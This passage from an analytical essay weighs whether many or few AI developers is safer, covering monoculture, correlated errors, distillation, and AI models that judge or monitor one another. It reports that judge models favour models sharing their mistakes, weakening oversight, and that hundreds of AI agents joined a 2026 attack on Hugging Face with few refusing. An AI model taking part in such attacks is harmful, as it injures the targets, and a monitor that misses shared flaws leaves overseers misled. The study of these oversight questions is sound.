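*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proved that a monoculture can do harm even when nothing unusual happens. In its model, two firms each hire one person, in random order. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use a shared algorithm that is more accurate. If both use the algorithm and it ranks the candidates badly, the second firm hires the next person on the same bad list. With its own ranking, the second firm might have found a strong candidate the algorithm missed.

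Suppose three candidates are worth 9, 3 and 0 to a firm. A firm's own ranking is perfect half the time and random otherwise, while the shared algorithm is perfect 56% of the time. The table shows the average value of the person a firm hires.

| | Rival ranks candidates itself | Rival uses the shared algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm ranks candidates itself | 5.19 | 5.09 |
| Firm uses the shared algorithm | 5.41 | 5.12 |

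A firm gains by using the algorithm whatever its rival does. But when both firms use it, each gets 5.12, less than the 5.19 each would get if neither used it. The loss is small in this example, and it occurs only because the firms compete for the same people.

The people being judged can also lose out. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, studied how often every system fails the same individual. Their measure is

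homogenisation = share of people whom every system fails / share expected if failures were independent

For the two developers in the first table, with c at 0.5, this ratio would be about ten. Bommasani and colleagues found that training systems on the same data reliably raised the ratio. Building systems on the same general-purpose model had mixed effects, depending on how the builders adapted the model. Customers who share a developer may therefore be able to avoid some shared failures by adapting its model in different ways.

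Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which each of 20 firms interviewed its top quarter of applicants. If the firms had ranked people at random, 0.3% of applicants would have received no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen AI model, about 20% received none. Some of those people may have been unsuitable for the job, so the difference may not all be error.

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, argue that most objections to monoculture fail. If the number of jobs is fixed, the number of people without one doesn't depend on how many algorithms employers use. They accept that a monoculture loses the benefit of combining different judgements, though one algorithm built from several others could restore it. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) also found no grave risk to overall welfare in its model of a hiring market.

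These replies are less convincing for safety failures, because the number of accidents isn't fixed in the way that the number of jobs is. When one applicant is rejected, the job stays open for someone else, but there is no such offsetting benefit when a flaw in a model lets attackers into every bank that uses it.

### Why do separate companies build similar models?

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* suggests three reasons why different companies' models make similar errors. The companies train on much of the same public internet, refine their models with similar human feedback, and use the same basic architecture. The study doesn't test these explanations, but other research supports the first.

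In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave models 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time. Answers from different models had an average similarity of 71% to 82%, while answers to unrelated requests scored 10% to 20%. DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o used some of the same phrases to advertise a phone case.

That comparison makes the models look more alike than they are, because any two answers to the same request will have something in common. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) found that 20% to 32% of answer pairs expressing different ideas still scored above 80%. Answers in the original study passed that mark two to three times as often, so some of the similarity is real. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that the published evidence doesn't establish a hivemind, but they don't rule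 one out.

The similarity may begin early in training. In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) took a model trained only on general text and taught it to follow instructions, using examples that included one comparing time to a sandwich. When asked for a metaphor about time, the model still most often compared it to a river. It learned the sandwich comparison only after they had repeated it five to seven times in the training data. If safety flaws persist in the same way, models from developers with very different safety training could still share the same flaws. But this was a small experiment about metaphors, and safety training uses far more examples.

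Developers also buy from the same suppliers. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) reports that the clients of Mercor, a start-up that hires experts to produce training data, have included Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In March 2026 hackers broke into Mercor through a widely used open-source tool and may have exposed several developers' training methods. A supplier could also give several developers data with the same errors.

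Some developers train directly on a rival's outputs, which is called distillation. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Anthropic also says that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had harvested outputs from OpenAI's models too. Anthropic competes with these companies and supports restrictions on selling them chips, so it has an interest in how people see the episode.

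Anthropic argues that models built this way are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. If so, imitation has the disadvantages of both many developers and few. It spreads dangerous abilities to more companies, any of which could fail, while keeping the models similar enough to have the same blind spots.

### Can one company's model check another's?

Testers increasingly use AI models to grade or monitor other models. This works poorly if the two models make the same mistakes. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) asked nine models to judge other models' answers without an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

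One judge, a model from the Chinese developer Alibaba's Qwen family, marked a smaller Qwen model as right 71% of the time and a larger model from Meta as right 67% of the time. On a multiple-choice version of the test, the smaller Qwen model had scored 41% and the Meta model 51%. Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. If a developer uses a model to check its newest release, the check may therefore become less useful each year.

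A judge from another company may still be too similar to the model it evaluates. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, found a way to pick models that differ more. They measured the similarity of 38 models by how well each pair's answers to everyday requests compress together. Pairs that wrote more differently were less likely to give the same wrong answers on unrelated tests. When models voted in groups of five, groups chosen for their differences gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers than other equally capable groups.

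That is a modest gain, but it costs little once the models exist. It is also a reason to care which developers leave the market. Testers could lose a useful check if a developer with unusual models left, but they would lose little from the exit of one whose models closely resemble another's.

Using many copies of one model can give a false sense of security. Tieman and Markou point out that hundreds of AI agents took part in the 2026 attack on Hugging Face and few refused. Adding more agents of the same kind would probably not have stopped the attack.

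### How do rivals keep one another in check?

Rivals have the skilled staff, computing power and commercial motive to search hard for each other's flaws. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025 and found weaknesses in both companies' models. During Anthropic's distillation investigation, other companies that had noticed the same people on their own systems sometimes helped, and Anthropic now shares warning signs with other developers.

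With more rivals, someone is more likely to notice a problem. If each rival had an independent 30% chance of finding a particular flaw, the chance that at least one of four would find it is 76%. The real gain would be smaller, since rivals use similar methods. They also have a reason to exaggerate what they find, so they need to publish enough evidence for others to check it.

Competition also makes it less risky for employees to object to an unsafe release, because they can move to a rival. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021. In 2024 Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's work on controlling very capable AI, resigned, said publicly that the company had put products ahead of safety, and joined Anthropic. If there were only one developer, an employee with such concerns would have to stay quiet or give up working at the frontier. But when cautious people leave, the company they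 worried about may become less careful.

Customers need alternatives too, especially if a developer has to withdraw a dangerous model. If two developers each serve half the market and one withdraws its model, the other has to double its capacity. With five equal developers, each of the remaining four needs only 25% more, so a government could much more easily order a withdrawal. Prosecutors faced a similar problem with the Big Four accounting firms, whose clients had few alternatives.

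But customers don't always reward safety. Someone annoyed by one model's refusals can switch to a less careful competitor. As with audits, competition helps safety only if customers can tell which developer is more careful.

### Evaluators who can't afford to lose a developer

Outside evaluators depend on developers for access to unreleased models. Lawrence Chan, the former METR researcher, told Axios that because companies give this access voluntarily, "you have to stay on their good side." He attributes the short testing periods and limited access to that dependence. Some evaluators have to share one connection to a model with other testers and soon reach its usage limit, so they can't run large tests before release.

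Evaluators have more freedom when there are more developers. If nine developers each account for an equal share of an evaluator's work, the evaluator loses 11% of that work by falling out with one. With three developers it would lose a third, and with only one it would have nothing left to evaluate. Changing who pays for audits wouldn't solve this, because evaluators can't buy access.

Having several developers also makes it easier to notice when one refuses outside testing. If eight companies give evaluators access and a ninth doesn't, customers and lawmakers can ask why. A lone developer could say that outside testing was impractical, and nobody would have a counterexample. But a legal right of access would help evaluators more than a tenth developer would, because without that right, all ten could set the terms of access.

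Weaker checks could cancel the main safety benefit of having fewer developers. In the illustration with independent failures, five developers with a 5% failure chance each have a 22.6% chance of at least one failure. If one leaves, that risk falls only if the other four each keep their failure chance below 6.2%. With two developers left, the threshold is 12%. Nobody has measured how much losing a rival changes a developer's behaviour, but a rise from 5% to 6.2% seems plausible.

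### Is concentrated power worth easier inspection?

Having few developers would also concentrate power. Quirke, Oozeer and colleagues (2025) warn in *Beyond Monoliths* that a handful of companies could control trillions of dollars and have great bargaining power over everyone else, which they consider undemocratic. A company in that position could lobby against safety rules or refuse inspections, and customers would have no comparable product to turn to. Hadshar and Davidson opposed merging the Western AGI projects mainly because of similar worries about power.

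Quirke and colleagues add that companies competing to dominate the market have an incentive to test too little and under-report risks. This is an argument against intense competition. A company that already dominated the market might feel less pressure to cut corners, but it would also have less to fear from being caught.

Their alternative is a system that sends each question to the best of thousands of specialised models, while separate models judge the results. Several of them work for Martian, which develops this kind of technology. They rely partly on Condorcet's jury theorem, under which a majority vote becomes more reliable as more independent judges join, provided each is right more than half the time. Five independent judges who are each right 70% of the time reach the right verdict 84% of the time. If a shared influence makes them all give the same verdict half the time, that falls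 to 77%. Thousands of models trained on similar data would therefore add much less reliability than the theorem suggests, although they would still spread power more widely.

The main counterargument is that a few large companies are easier to inspect. Hedden and Raghavan make a similar point about hiring, where discrimination may be easier to find and remove if one algorithm makes every decision. For AI developers, the advantage comes partly from staffing. If only 54 people were qualified to work as resident auditors, nine developers could have six each, while two could have 27 each. The larger teams could examine many more training runs and internal uses. When they found a flaw, one correction would protect a larger share of users.

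But inspectors need permission as well as time. A government can threaten to revoke the licence of one of nine developers and expect customers to manage without it. The same threat is much less believable against a company that hospitals, banks and the government rely on. Inspectors of a single company would also have no similar developer to compare it with, so they might mistake an unsafe practice for a normal one. Easier inspection is therefore a stronger argument for concentration if inspectors already have a legal right of access and the government could keep essential services running without the company's models.
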